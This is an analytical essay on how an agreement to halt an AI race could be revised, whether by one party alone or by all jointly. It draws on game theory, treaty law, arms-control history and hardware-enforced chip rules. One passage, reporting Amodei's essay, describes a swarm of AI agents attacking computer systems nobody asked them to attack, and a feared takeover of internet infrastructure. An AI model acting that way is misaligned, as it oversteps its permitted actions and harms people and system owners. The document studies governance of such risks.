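# Unilateral and joint rights to revise an agreement to halt an AI race

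## What an AI race is and what an agreement to halt it would contain

An AI race is a competition in which companies or states each try to build more capable artificial intelligence before the others do. In a halt agreement, such rivals agree to stop developing more capable AI or to cap its development at some level. The companies and states that take on the agreement's obligations are its parties. To work, a halt agreement has to prevent any one party from resuming alone. Whether it also has to prevent all the parties from changing the terms together is a separate question. An agreement that nobody could change would have its own dangers, because AI research moves quickly and a limit that suits one year may be useless or harmful two years later.

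As of early December 2026, no halt agreement appears to be in force between companies or between states, so the evidence about how one would fare is indirect. It comes from game theory (the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose), treaty law, the history of arms control, and the draft AI agreements of 2025 and 2026.

### Why rivals race when they would rather slow down

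Two developers in an AI race may both think they are building AI faster than they can make it safe. Both would prefer that both slow down, but each controls only its own speed. If only one slows down, it loses customers, staff and perhaps a military edge, and the other builds the dangerous system anyway. So each keeps going because the other does. Social scientists call this a collective action problem, in which everyone acts sensibly given what the others are doing, yet everyone ends up worse off than if they had all acted differently.

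A developer may keep racing because it fears its rival will carry on, or because it is tempted to pull ahead, and these motives call for different remedies. If fear were the only motive, reliable information that the rival had stopped would be enough. But a developer that knows its rival has stopped may see the best chance it will ever get to pull ahead, and better information only makes that chance clearer. To counter temptation, an agreement needs to leave a developer worse off if it defects, meaning that it resumes forbidden development while the others keep to the agreement.

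Employees of the leading AI companies describe their own position in much the same way in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement published that July. The signers include Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They warn that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, that capabilities could then grow beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results, and that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" down. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that a deliberate slowdown would need. One copy of the statement has 1,171 signatures. Leicht and Singer (2026) report nearly 1,400 by mid-September in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, a discussion from the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy institute.

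The statement is good evidence of the fear but weaker evidence that the companies would accept a binding limit, since the signers were employees and asked for the option of slowing, which doesn't affect their employers until somebody uses it. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* (2026), Connor Martin, who formerly negotiated national security agreements with companies at the US Treasury, distinguishes whether the top companies should slow down from whether they will. A company's leaders can sincerely believe they should while its finances push the other way. Martin argues that moving money and computers from capability to safety makes business sense only when an extra dollar of safety work brings in at least as much as capability work would have. Martin's example is Anthropic, which lost $8 billion on its operations in 2025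 and has tied up much of its cash in commitments to build infrastructure. A company in that position is tempted to keep putting money into capability, whatever its chief executive has signed.

### Limits, verification and enforcement

An agreement to halt an AI race needs limits on what the parties may do, a way to check that they comply, consequences if they do not, and rules for changing the terms or leaving.

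The limit is hard to write. In the discussion with Singer, Leicht lists several things that a standard for slower development could measure: what the models can do, how a company allocates its computing power, or how it divides its resources between running present models and developing new ones. A limit on capability comes closest to what people worry about, but a developer may learn what a model can do only after building it. A developer or an inspector can, however, estimate computing power beforehand.

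Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that computers perform while producing a model, and a limit on it forbids any training run above a set total. Engineers commonly estimate the total for a large language model as six times the number of adjustable parameters times the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in its training text. A model with one trillion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens would need 6 × 10¹² × (2 × 10¹³), or about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 100,000 chips would finish the run in about five weeks, while 1,000 chips would need nine and a half years. A limit on training compute is therefore partly a limit on large collections of chips, which are expensive, use a lot of electricity and are difficult to hide.

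A cap on the operations in a training run weakens over time, because researchers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same number of operations. If efficiency doubled every year, a run at the cap would deliver after three years what once took eight times as many operations. Parties who wanted to hold capability constant would have to keep lowering the cap. Parties might also want to raise it, if safety research succeeded and they came to trust larger models. A revision is "tightening" if it permits less AI development and "loosening" if it permits more.

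Verification means checking that each party is keeping to the agreement. In the proposal that has had the most attention, outside evaluators work inside each company with access much like an employee's. Leicht calls these embedded evaluators the most obvious mechanism, since they could read internal logs and communications as well as test models, but thinks that government agencies or rival companies could also do the inspecting. Singer is more cautious, because the science of verification is young and it is not yet clear what is technically possible. The rest of the agreement depends on verification, because a party that cannot tell whether its rival has stopped still has the fear that drove the race.

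Enforcement is the response to a breach of the agreement. Within a country, the government can write the limit into law and punish companies that break it, which is the role Leicht gives to government once the industry has agreed on a standard. States have no government above them, so they have to respond to each other's breaches themselves. They can impose sanctions, withhold chips, or resume development, but each of these measures depends on somebody's later decision to use it. Some designers would rather build part of the response into the technology, for example with chips designed not to run forbidden training. Machine enforcement here means carrying out an agreement's terms through hardware or AI systems instead of relying only on the parties' later choices.

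### Changing the terms, alone or together

The remaining part of the agreement is the rules for revision and exit. An ordinary contract shows why they matter. Two neighbours own houses side by side on a hill, and each would like to add a storey for the view. But if one builds, the other loses the view and will want to build even higher, so they sign a contract limiting both houses to two storeys for thirty years.

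Suppose first that the contract lets either neighbour cancel on ninety days' notice. Each then has a right of unilateral revision. A party with this right can change its own obligations, including by withdrawing, without the others' consent. A neighbour who cancels, waits ninety days and then builds has broken no promise, while one who builds without notice has defected. The other neighbour loses the view either way, but the notice period gives them time to respond, perhaps by hiring a builder too.

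Now suppose that the contract can change only if both neighbours sign. This is joint revision, in which a change takes effect only if every member of a named group consents. Neither neighbour has to worry that the other will add a storey without their agreement. But if both families grow and both owners want the extra room, they can sign an amendment and each add a storey.

The named group is the revising group, and it can be smaller than the list of parties. If a third neighbour signs the contract but a clause lets the first two amend it, the third must accept changes that do not require their consent. Tenants in a cottage behind the two houses never signed the contract, but they may lose their daylight when the extra storeys go up. An outsider to a revision is anyone affected by the agreement who is not a party to it, or whose consent the revision does not require.

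Even in this small case, joint revision can go wrong in at least two ways. One neighbour may be a holdout, blocking an amendment the other badly needs, either out of conviction or in the hope of being paid to agree. Or the two may agree easily because the cottage bears the cost. This is a collusive revision, one that benefits the revising group by shifting harm or risk onto outsiders. In an agreement on AI, those outsiders would be most of the world's population.

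Joint revision still deserves serious attention because it can increase trust. A credible commitment is a promise that others have good reason to expect the promiser to keep. Each neighbour's promise is easier to believe when neither can change the agreement without the other's signature. But householders and companies can also sue over a broken contract. States mostly have no court that can force them to keep an agreement, so it is much less certain that the same reasoning applies to them.

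### Pledges and talks in late 2026

Most of the proposals made in 2026 stop short of a halt. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay published in September, is the fullest of them. Amodei gave two reasons for a change of mind. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its own successors, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. Second, in what Amodei calls the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm, no better aligned, could take over much of the internet's infrastructure. Amodei thought an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on safety research.

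The essay sets out three steps:

1. Each leading company gives embedded evaluators continuing access, so that outsiders can verify what it promises. Anthropic committed itself to this step alone.
2. Companies in democratic countries coordinate on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

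One company can take the first step alone, because letting evaluators in does not require it to fall behind. The other two steps face the collective action problem. Amodei also says that pacing does not mean halting technical progress. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published in November, he calls stopping or pausing AI development both infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. The same essay proposes legislation with speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. A speed limit is milder than a halt, but a company that observes one has the same worry about whether its rivals do, and somebody must still have the power to change the limit.

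On 29 September, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of safeguards for companies that train and deploy leading models: internal controls, an internal team to check them, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee to oversee the other three. None of these safeguards caps development. Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

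Martin and Mascellino differ on how firmly the companies committed themselves. In the passage Martin quotes on the four layers, the signers say they "believe" each company "should" adopt them. Martin observes that a government lawyer would strike both words from a real agreement, because nobody could ever show that a company had broken a promise worded that way. The word "will" appears only near the end, where the companies say they will meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. Mascellino, however, reports that the signers committed to the measures even if these never become law.

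Neither account mentions a procedure for amending or leaving the accord. On Martin's reading, it hardly needs one, because a company can stop following a recommendation whenever it likes. Each signer therefore has, in effect, a full right to revise the accord unilaterally and without notice. The regular meetings are the closest thing to a forum for joint revision, but they don't establish whose consent a change requires.

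There is even less between the United States and China. Leicht and Singer recount that China's foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's call as "fearmongering". Singer thinks the reaction reflects geopolitics more than a settled position, and reasonably predicts that it may soften as Chinese companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. Within two weeks, the two governments had at least agreed to talk. After Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) listed a new dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with an exchange due in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) described the summit as having produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts saw value in working groups that might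 keep disputes from escalating. By 11 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was saying that the dialogue had begun, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports Bessent saying afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in major military decisions that use AI. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi urged the two countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, but mentions no agreement on military decisions. Two governments that describe the same conversation so differently are some way from agreeing on a text that they could later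 revise.

Neither government offered to slow down. At the same gathering, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Bessent argued that American companies had to keep their technological lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, and in the same week the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips. This counts against the assumption that the rivals would prefer a slower pace if they could trust each other. Many of the engineers say they would, but neither government has said so, and an agreement between them would first require both to want a slower pace.

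If that wish appears, the drafters will have to specify what triggers the pause, what lifts it and who adjudicates. Anthropic set out these requirements for a credible pause in a mid-2026 essay on recursive self-improvement. Deciding what lifts the pause, and who may lift it, means deciding how the agreement can be revised. If any one party may lift the pause, it lasts only as long as the least patient party wants. If every party must agree, nobody can restart the race alone, but one party can keep an outdated limit in place by refusing, and a unanimous decision can still endanger people whom nobody consulted. Under what conditions, if any, can a halt agreement be credible when its parties may change the terms together but not alone?

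## Why a halt may need to bind each party only against acting alone

Suppose two rivals, A and B, can each either hold (stop developing more capable AI) or race. Each party's score for an outcome combines its safety, wealth and power. If both hold, each gets 3. If one races while the other holds, the racer gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 1.

| | B holds | B races |
|---|---|---|
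| **A holds** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **A races** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

Game theorists call a game with this order of scores a prisoners' dilemma. If B holds, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding. So A races whatever it expects B to do. B reasons the same way, and each gets 1 when both could have had 3 by holding. Most of the argument depends only on the order of the scores.

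In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Gan (2026) gets the same order of payoffs for a pause between the United States and China. Each country values its survival at 1 and strategic control at 4, and expects half of that control unless one side develops alone. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one develops and 40% if both do. Developing subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff and pausing subtracts 0.2. If both pause, each country gets 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5, while a country that develops alone gets 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 = 3.2. If both develop, each gets 1.0, and a country that pauses while the other develops gets 0.6. Gan admits that no evidence guides the values for survival and control, so the example shows which beliefs would produce the dilemma, but not whether the two countries hold them.

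### Who may lift the halt

Suppose A and B sign a halt and can usually detect and punish a party that breaks it. The clause about resuming still matters a lot.

If the clause lets either party resume at will, resuming breaks no promise and brings no penalty. The scores are the same as before anyone signed, so both parties race and each gets 1. A withdrawal clause with a notice period would delay the race, but the parties would still be tempted to resume it.

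If the clause lets development resume only when A and B both agree, both vote against resuming, because it would lower their scores from 3 each to 1 each. A was tempted by the outcome in which A races and B holds, but A cannot reach that outcome by a vote, because B would have to agree to a score of 0. So the halt survives a joint right to resume, though a free right to resume alone would destroy it.

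A permanent ban would also give the parties 3 each, so at this stage they have no reason to prefer the joint right. But suppose safety research then succeeds, and A and B learn how to develop more capable AI under shared supervision, at a risk both can accept. Doing so would give them 5 each. The joint right lets them sign new terms and get the 5, while a permanent ban would keep them at 3. If each had been free to resume alone, they would have been racing from the start, perhaps leaving too little time for the research to succeed.

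The new terms have to bind the parties as firmly as the old ones did. A party that evaded supervision while its rival complied might score 6, so supervised development contains a dilemma of its own. A and B are voting to replace one limit with another. Neither would vote to abolish the limit altogether, because both would expect to race again.

The prospect of a good revision may make the halt easier to keep. Suppose that B catches A racing in secret, early enough to respond, with probability p, and then races too. A can expect 4(1 − p) + p, or 4 − 3p, from cheating. Holding is worth 3, so cheating stops being attractive once p reaches one third (about 32% with Gan's payoffs). If there is also a one-in-four chance that safety research will succeed and raise both parties' payoffs to 5, holding is worth 3.5 on average, and a one-in-six chance of detection is enough to deter A. This assumes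 that a party that cheats loses its place in the supervised development that would have followed.

Gan reports a similar effect when both countries commit to the same safety research during the pause. In the example, this commitment raises the value of cooperation only from 2.5 to 2.6, but the pause remains worth its monitoring costs for 25.5 months instead of 18.9.

A defender of the permanent ban could reply that the parties may misjudge whether the research has succeeded. Suppose they are wrong with probability e, in which case supervised development gives each party 0. Revising is then worth 5(1 − e) on average, which is more than 3 if e is below 40%. But if each party loses 20 when they are wrong, revising is worth 5 − 25e, which is more than 3 only if e is below 8%. People who think a mistake could end in human extinction will put the loss much higher. For them the tolerable error rate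 is close to zero, and a ban that nobody can lift looks much more sensible. They could accept everything in the table and still reject joint revision, because they doubt the parties' judgement.

Such a ban is hard to create, however. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which sets general rules for treaties, allows the parties to end a treaty at any time if all of them consent (quoted in Finke 2026, *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*). So states that called their halt permanent could still agree to end it.

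### The consent rule

As in the votes between A and B, a revision passes only if every member of the revising group expects to be no worse off under the new terms than under the current ones. If Vᵢ(x) is the value that member i expects from terms x, the condition is Vᵢ(new) ≥ Vᵢ(old) for every member i.

One party may refuse a revision even if it raises the total score. A revision that gave A 6 and B 2 would raise the total from 6 to 8, but B would refuse because its own score would fall from 3 to 2. If A could transfer 1.5 of its gain to B, perhaps as chips or access to its models, the scores would become 4.5 and 3.5, and both could sign.

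The rule also has limits. It depends on what the members expect, and they can all be wrong. It permits collusive revisions, and a holdout may still refuse a change that satisfies the rule.

### Stability against one party and against several

The standard test of whether an agreement will last is whether it is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. In the payoff table, the only Nash equilibrium is for both parties to race. Enforcement changes this by penalizing a party that races while the other holds. With a penalty of 2, racing alone brings 4 − 2 = 2, so both parties do better to keep holding.

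Even then, racing by both sides is an equilibrium, because a party's payoff would fall from 1 to 0 if it stopped alone. Gan gets the same result in a more detailed model with monitoring. Enforcement makes a halt possible, but the parties still have to stop together.

The Nash test checks only whether any player would gain by departing alone. *Coalition-Proof Nash Equilibria I* (Bernheim, Peleg and Whinston, 1987) points out that this is not enough when players can talk freely but cannot bind themselves, because a group may arrange a departure that suits all its members. Robert Aumann had proposed a stricter test in 1959. *Coalition-Proof Equilibrium* (Moreno and Wooders, 1996) defines a strong equilibrium as an agreement from which no group of players, including all of them together, has a joint departure that makes every member better off.

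The prisoners' dilemma without enforcement has no strong equilibrium, an outcome that no party or group of parties can gain by leaving. If both parties hold, either can gain by racing, and if both race, they can both gain by holding. Moreno and Wooders think this test is too strict because it counts departures that would themselves collapse. If two racers agreed to stop without enforcement, for example, each would be tempted to start again at once. The coalition-proof equilibrium of Bernheim, Peleg and Whinston therefore counts only self-enforcing departures, meaning that no smaller group within the departing group could gain from a further self-enforcing departure. Racing by both parties passes this test, which is a bad sign for any halt that rests on talk alone.

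With the penalty of 2 in place, holding passes all of these tests. Neither party gains by racing alone, and A and B have no joint move that gives both of them more than 3. Once safety research succeeds, the halt is still a Nash equilibrium but no longer a strong one, because the parties can get 5 each by moving together. If the halt can be revised only by unanimous consent, no party can change it alone, but all of them can change it together when they prefer something else. Requiring the halt to be a strong equilibrium in all circumstances would be a mistake, because it would mean ruling out every discovery that might give the parties a better option.

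### Renegotiation between computer programs

A more recent branch of game theory supplies a precise model of revising from a secure starting point. In a program game, each player submits a computer program that reads the other player's program before it acts. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, give the programs a procedure for renegotiating:

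1. Each program contains a default, which is what it would do without renegotiation.
2. Each program works out what would happen if both followed their defaults.
3. Each program identifies an alternative to that outcome that leaves no player worse off.
4. If both programs identify the same alternative, they carry it out. Otherwise they follow their defaults.

Their example is two AI assistants arranging a meeting for two people. The first slot is worth 3 to one person and 1 to the other, the second reverses those values, and the third is worth 1 to each. If the assistants pick different slots, there is no meeting and both people get 0. This happens if each assistant insists on its own principal's favourite. But if both have the third slot as a fallback if they would otherwise disagree, they switch to it and each person gets 1.

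DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that replacing the default programs with ones that renegotiate in the same way never leaves a player worse off and sometimes helps. They also prove that players will be willing to use such programs if they are certain nobody will punish them for it. In a halt agreement, the halt would be the default and supervised development the alternative, and governments may not be certain of this. A government that reveals the terms on which it would loosen the halt may find its rival asking for more, and if it fears that, it may keep quiet about changes that would benefit both sides.

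The parties may also prefer different alternatives. Suppose that safety research makes two sets of terms possible, one giving A 6 and B 4, the other giving A 4 and B 6. If each party's program accepts only that party's favourite, the programs find no match and both parties stay at 3. DiGiovanni and colleagues have a partial solution, in which each program offers a set of acceptable outcomes and adjusts it to the other program. Under further assumptions about what the parties believe, each can then secure at least the lowest score it would get in any efficient outcome, meaning one where neither party can do better without the other doing worse. Here that would be 4 each instead of 3, if some arrangement gives both of them that score.

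Governments cannot read each other's intentions like source code, so these results apply only loosely to diplomacy. They apply more closely to some proposals for machine enforcement. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes AI chips with a built-in processor that enforces rules on what the chips may compute. The chips would accept new rules only if all the participants, or a large fraction of them, signed cryptographically, so no state could rewrite the rules alone.

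A companion report, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), describes a looser arrangement. Each party locks its own chips to a set of rules for a fixed term, provided the others do the same, and cannot undo the lock early. The parties agree to renew some time before the term ends, so that if one does not, the others have some warning.

### If the parties value the outcomes differently

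The argument assumed the scores 4, 3, 1, 0, which real parties may not share. A party that fears AI enough may not want to race alone. Suppose racing alone scores 2.5 instead of 4, and the other scores stay the same. If A thinks that B will hold with probability q, holding is worth 3q to A and racing is worth 2.5q + (1 − q), so holding is better when q is above two thirds. A right to resume alone then no longer makes the halt certain to fail, but the outcome depends on how far each side trusts the other not to use that right.

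In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (2026), Shlomit Wagman, a fellow at the Harvard Kennedy School, similarly argues that restraint makes sense for either country only when it is confident enough that the other is restrained too. Removing each country's right to revise the agreement alone helps build that confidence, though each still has to guess whether the other is secretly breaching it.

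Aarne and Petrie also think that fear of catastrophe could do much to keep both sides in an agreement. In their simple model, each side values winning the race at 1.5 times the present balance of power, and the first to defect has a 75% chance of winning. A 10% risk of catastrophe might then be enough to deter both sides from defecting. If either side values victory much more highly, the original dilemma returns.

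Greater fear of a race can make one harder to deter. Suppose a race between both sides is so dangerous that it scores −1, while a party left behind still gets 0. B can no longer credibly threaten to race if A does, because carrying out the threat would leave B worse off than doing nothing. This problem arises in Gan's model when it uses the risks from the scenario it draws on, which are an 80% chance of catastrophe if both countries race and 2.3% if they keep to a 36-month pause. At first, the leading country would rather wait than respond to a breakout by its rival. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race more survivable, and the threat becomes credible after 6.1 months. At Gan's baseline monitoring cost, the agreement then works only until month 10.4. Parties with beliefs like these would need a penalty other than racing, such as sanctions or the loss of chip supplies.

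### Free and authorised consent

A rule of unanimous consent protects a party only when the halt already binds the others against acting alone. Under the rule, each party compares the new terms with the current ones, assuming that the current terms stay in force if the vote fails. A threat can undermine that assumption. Suppose A demands a revision that gives A 4 and B 1.5, and says it will race if B refuses. If B trusts the enforcement of the halt, it compares 1.5 with the 3 it gets now and refuses. If B thinks A can race with impunity, it expects refusal to leave each party with 1 at best, so it signs. The revision then has unanimous consent even though it halves B's score.

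Deception is a harder case. Aarne and Petrie imagine a state that finds a way around the locks on its own chips, then refuses to sign any change to the rules. The other states remain under restrictions that the cheat has escaped. In the payoff table this is the outcome of 4 and 0, except that the victim needs the cheat's permission before it can respond. Aarne and Petrie think even the possibility of this could make such an agreement unacceptable to many important states. They conclude that an agreement based on verification, without locked chips, would probably be more stable, since each side could abandon it as soon as it caught the other cheating.

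Joint revision cannot safely cover the response to a breach, because the party in breach could veto it. So the agreement has to let the injured party respond without the other's consent. But a party that wants to resume development could then accuse its rival of a breach as a pretext. Someone has to decide whether the accusation is true, and if each party may decide for itself, either one can in effect resume alone.

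A signature also has to come from somebody with the authority to give it. A leader who gains personally from a revision may approve it while expecting the country to lose, and a thief with the right cryptographic key may approve it without representing anyone. Both approvals would satisfy the formal procedure. Even a proper signatory can mislead the others by signing twice. Aarne and Petrie describe a system in which new rules need every state's signature, but one state or a few can extend the old rules. A state could openly sign stricter rules and secretly extend the old ones for some of its own data centres, where the chips could not detect that stricter rules existed. One remedy Aarne and Petrie suggest is a signing device that gives every approval a serial number or time stamp, so that a state cannot issue two conflicting approvals unnoticed.

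### Changes agreed by only some of the parties

Suppose C joins A and B, each gets 3 if all three hold to the halt, and the agreement lets any two of them amend it. A and B could free themselves while keeping C bound, which would give them 3.5 each and C 0. If each party thinks it is equally likely to be the one left out, it expects 7/3, or about 2.3, from signing, which is less than 3 but more than the 1 it gets from a race. But a party that is sure the other two will combine against it expects 0 and will not sign.

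A game used by Moreno and Wooders shows how checking the parties one at a time would miss this danger. Three players each choose heads or tails. If all three match, the first two players win a penny each and the third loses two. Otherwise the third player wins two pennies and the others lose one each. Suppose that the first two choose heads and the third chooses tails. No player can do better by switching alone, so this outcome passes the Nash test. But if the first two both switch to tails, each wins a penny instead of losing one, at the third player's expense. Neither would then have a reason to back out, since a penny is the most either can win.

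The same thing could happen with rules for chips. Aarne and Petrie warn that if a vote of only some states can change the rules, those states could combine against one that has too few votes to block them. They might throttle a type of chip or model that it relies on, or try to force it to share its technology. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect that major states would insist on a veto.

No revision should therefore loosen the limits on some parties while binding others who have not agreed to it. Smaller groups can have more freedom to tighten limits. If parties A and B accept stricter limits on themselves alone, party C keeps everything the agreement gave it and has little reason to object.

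### Preparing for the end of the halt

While the halt is in force, a developer can still buy chips, build data centres, hire researchers and plan the training run it will start on the first day after the halt. Finke raises this as a problem for agreements with a fixed expiry date. Developers who are confident that nobody will renew the agreement can spend the remaining time preparing to go faster.

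Joint revision sets no date for lifting the halt, but parties that expect a revision can prepare for it too. Suppose supervised development is worth 5 to each party if neither has prepared to get a head start. If only one has, it gets 5.5 and the other gets 2. If both have, they are soon racing again and get 2.5 each. Each party does better by preparing, whatever the other does, so both prepare. They then expect 2.5 from lifting the halt and 3 from keeping it, so they vote to keep it. Although the safety research has succeeded, they can't use it, because each is ready to exploit the end of the halt.

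Preparation also makes the halt harder to enforce while it lasts. In Gan's model, the leading country starts six months ahead, and computing power doubles every six months even while both countries pause. If the follower secretly resumes on the first day of the pause, it needs 12 months to catch up with the leader, which is still paused. After one year of compliance it would need 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7. The leader's capability lead stays the same, but it has less time to notice a breach and respond. It therefore has to monitor more intensively, and eventually the monitoring costs more than the pause is worth to either side. In Gan's main example this happens after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the period to 31.8 months, while doubling it rules out an agreement from the start.

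Rivals that are closer together have less time. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader and was still six months behind, it could catch up in 4.4 months, and at the baseline cost Gan's pause would never be worth monitoring. Gan chose the inputs for illustration, so the resulting dates don't forecast how long a treaty would last. The trend is more reliable than the dates, because a secret restart gets faster as long as chips accumulate during a halt, and an agreement that does nothing about this becomes weaker each year.

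An agreement can respond by limiting the accumulation of chips as well as their use in training, though Finke warns that covering preparation makes the limits harder to enforce. It can also make a head start less valuable. Finke imagines the parties raising a cap on training compute in small steps, so that a party that had stockpiled chips would have few legal uses for them on the first day. Requiring consent to lift the halt has an advantage here over setting a fixed expiry date. If A has prepared too much, B can refuse consent until A does something about it, whereas a fixed date would end the halt regardless of how much A had stockpiled.

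### Forgiving a past breach

Suppose A defects, and the agreed penalty is for both parties to race for a while. Racing cuts B's payoff from 3 to 1 as well as A's, so once the breach is over both would rather waive the penalty and go back to holding. If A foresees this, the penalty does not deter it. Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, raise this objection to any punishment that hurts the punisher, and they look for penalties that the injured side would want to carry out. In the repeated prisoners' dilemma, one such penalty requires the cheat to cooperate for some rounds while the injured player does not. If the players care enough about the future, this can support any outcome that gives both of them more than permanent conflict would. Applied literally to a halt, it would mean that B develops AI while A holds, which is dangerous in itself, so a payment in money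 or chips would be safer. Rabin, in *Reneging and Renegotiation*, adds that players are likely to distrust the later promises of someone who has cheated, and shows that in some games this allows much more cooperation than Farrell and Maskin's approach. The parties can also agree that revisions change only future obligations and cannot cancel a penalty that A already owes. Since A and B could later agree to delete that clause too, it is safer to put the penalty outside their control, for example by having each party leave a deposit with a third party that pays out after a breach even if both of them ask it not to.

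## What happens when one party may leave or loosen on its own

Treaties usually let a party leave without the others' consent. *Exit, No Exit* (Koremenos and Nau, 2010) found an exit clause in 60% of a random sample of 142 treaties, though more than half of the security agreements in the sample had none. States seldom use these clauses. *Terminating Treaties* (Helfer, 2012) reports 1,546 withdrawals from multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004, but they came from only 191 of the 5,416 treaties on record. Even if withdrawals are rare, a single one would end a halt between the two leading AI powers.

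An agreement may let a party leave on its own once it has given notice, or only if something extraordinary has happened. It may also let a party stay and loosen its own limits to match a rival.

### If the treaty has no exit clause

If a halt treaty has no withdrawal clause, Article 56 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties presumes that no party may withdraw, unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies such a right. Even if an exception applies, the departing state must give the others twelve months' notice.

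Helfer describes the article as an uneasy compromise. Humphrey Waldock, one of the lawyers who prepared it, wanted to list the treaties that states could leave, such as trade agreements and alliances, and those that would continue indefinitely, such as peace, boundary and disarmament treaties. The drafters disagreed about the lists and left them out. Still, a halt to AI development looks more like disarmament than trade, so a state would find it harder to claim an implied right to leave it than to leave a trade agreement.

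A party could instead plead that circumstances had changed. Article 62 allows this plea only if the change is fundamental, the parties did not foresee it, the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms what they still have to do. Finke thinks the most likely case is a state outside the agreement gaining a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the parties have. But anyone drafting a halt today would foresee that, and the more openly the text discussed the danger, the weaker the plea would be. Article 62 also bars a state from making the plea if its own breach caused the change.

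North Korea tested the default rule in 1997, when it tried to leave the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a human rights treaty with no exit clause. The UN Secretary-General replied that North Korea needed every other party's consent. In 2000 it submitted an overdue report under the covenant, apparently accepting that it was still a member. Other governments have left international bodies that had no exit clause and returned within a few years, as Indonesia did after leaving the United Nations in 1965. Helfer (2005), in *Exiting Treaties*, concludes that some states will leave under enough pressure, whatever the rule is. In an AI race, a state that left for a few years could finish the forbidden work in that time, so its return would repair little.

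Treaties that expressly prohibit withdrawal are even rarer. In *Taking Stock of Three Generations of Research on Treaty Exit* (2019), Helfer knew of none. The closest example in *Exiting Treaties* is the 1934 treaty on Guantánamo Bay, under which the American lease continues until both governments agree to change it or the United States abandons the base. Cuba's government has wanted the base back since the 1959 revolution, but it can revise the lease only jointly and cannot end it alone. States fear ending up in this position when they are offered a treaty without an exit.

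### Leaving for "extraordinary events"

Arms control treaties commonly allow withdrawal but require a reason. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union limited their defences against long-range missiles. Either could leave on six months' notice if it decided that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty had jeopardised its supreme interests, and it had to say what the events were. Helfer points out that the departing state judges for itself whether it has met this condition. The other side can dispute the reason but cannot block the withdrawal.

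The United States gave notice in December 2001 that it would leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and it left the following June. Finke quotes President Bush's public explanation that the treaty hindered the government from developing protection against missile attacks by terrorists or "rogue" states. Bush did not accuse Russia of anything in this explanation, and Russia would have lost the treaty even if it had kept every promise in it.

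Russia responded by declaring that it was no longer bound by START II, a treaty on multiple-warhead missiles that had never come into force, but no sudden race followed. Russia had thousands of warheads, far more than any defence the United States could build in the next few years could stop. The American exit was tolerable because any advantage from it would come slowly. A party that leaves an AI halt might gain an advantage much faster.

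The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, has a similar clause that requires three months' notice. According to Ford's *Deterring or Dissuading NPT Withdrawal*, North Korea gave notice in March 1993 after being caught in undeclared plutonium work. It retracted the notice one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect. In January 2003, after American officials confronted it with evidence of secret uranium work, it revived the old notice. It argued that it had to wait only one more day, because the rest of the three months had run in 1993 (Bunn and Timerbaev 2005). North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

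Many states still refuse to recognise North Korea's withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but North Korea still has the bomb. *The Role of Detection in Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime* (Peh and Park) argues that people who call the treaty a failure overlook that its inspections exposed the violations and gave other governments legitimate grounds to respond. This is a fair defence of the inspections, but under an AI halt, exposure helps only if somebody can act on it before the departing state finishes building the AI that the halt prohibited.

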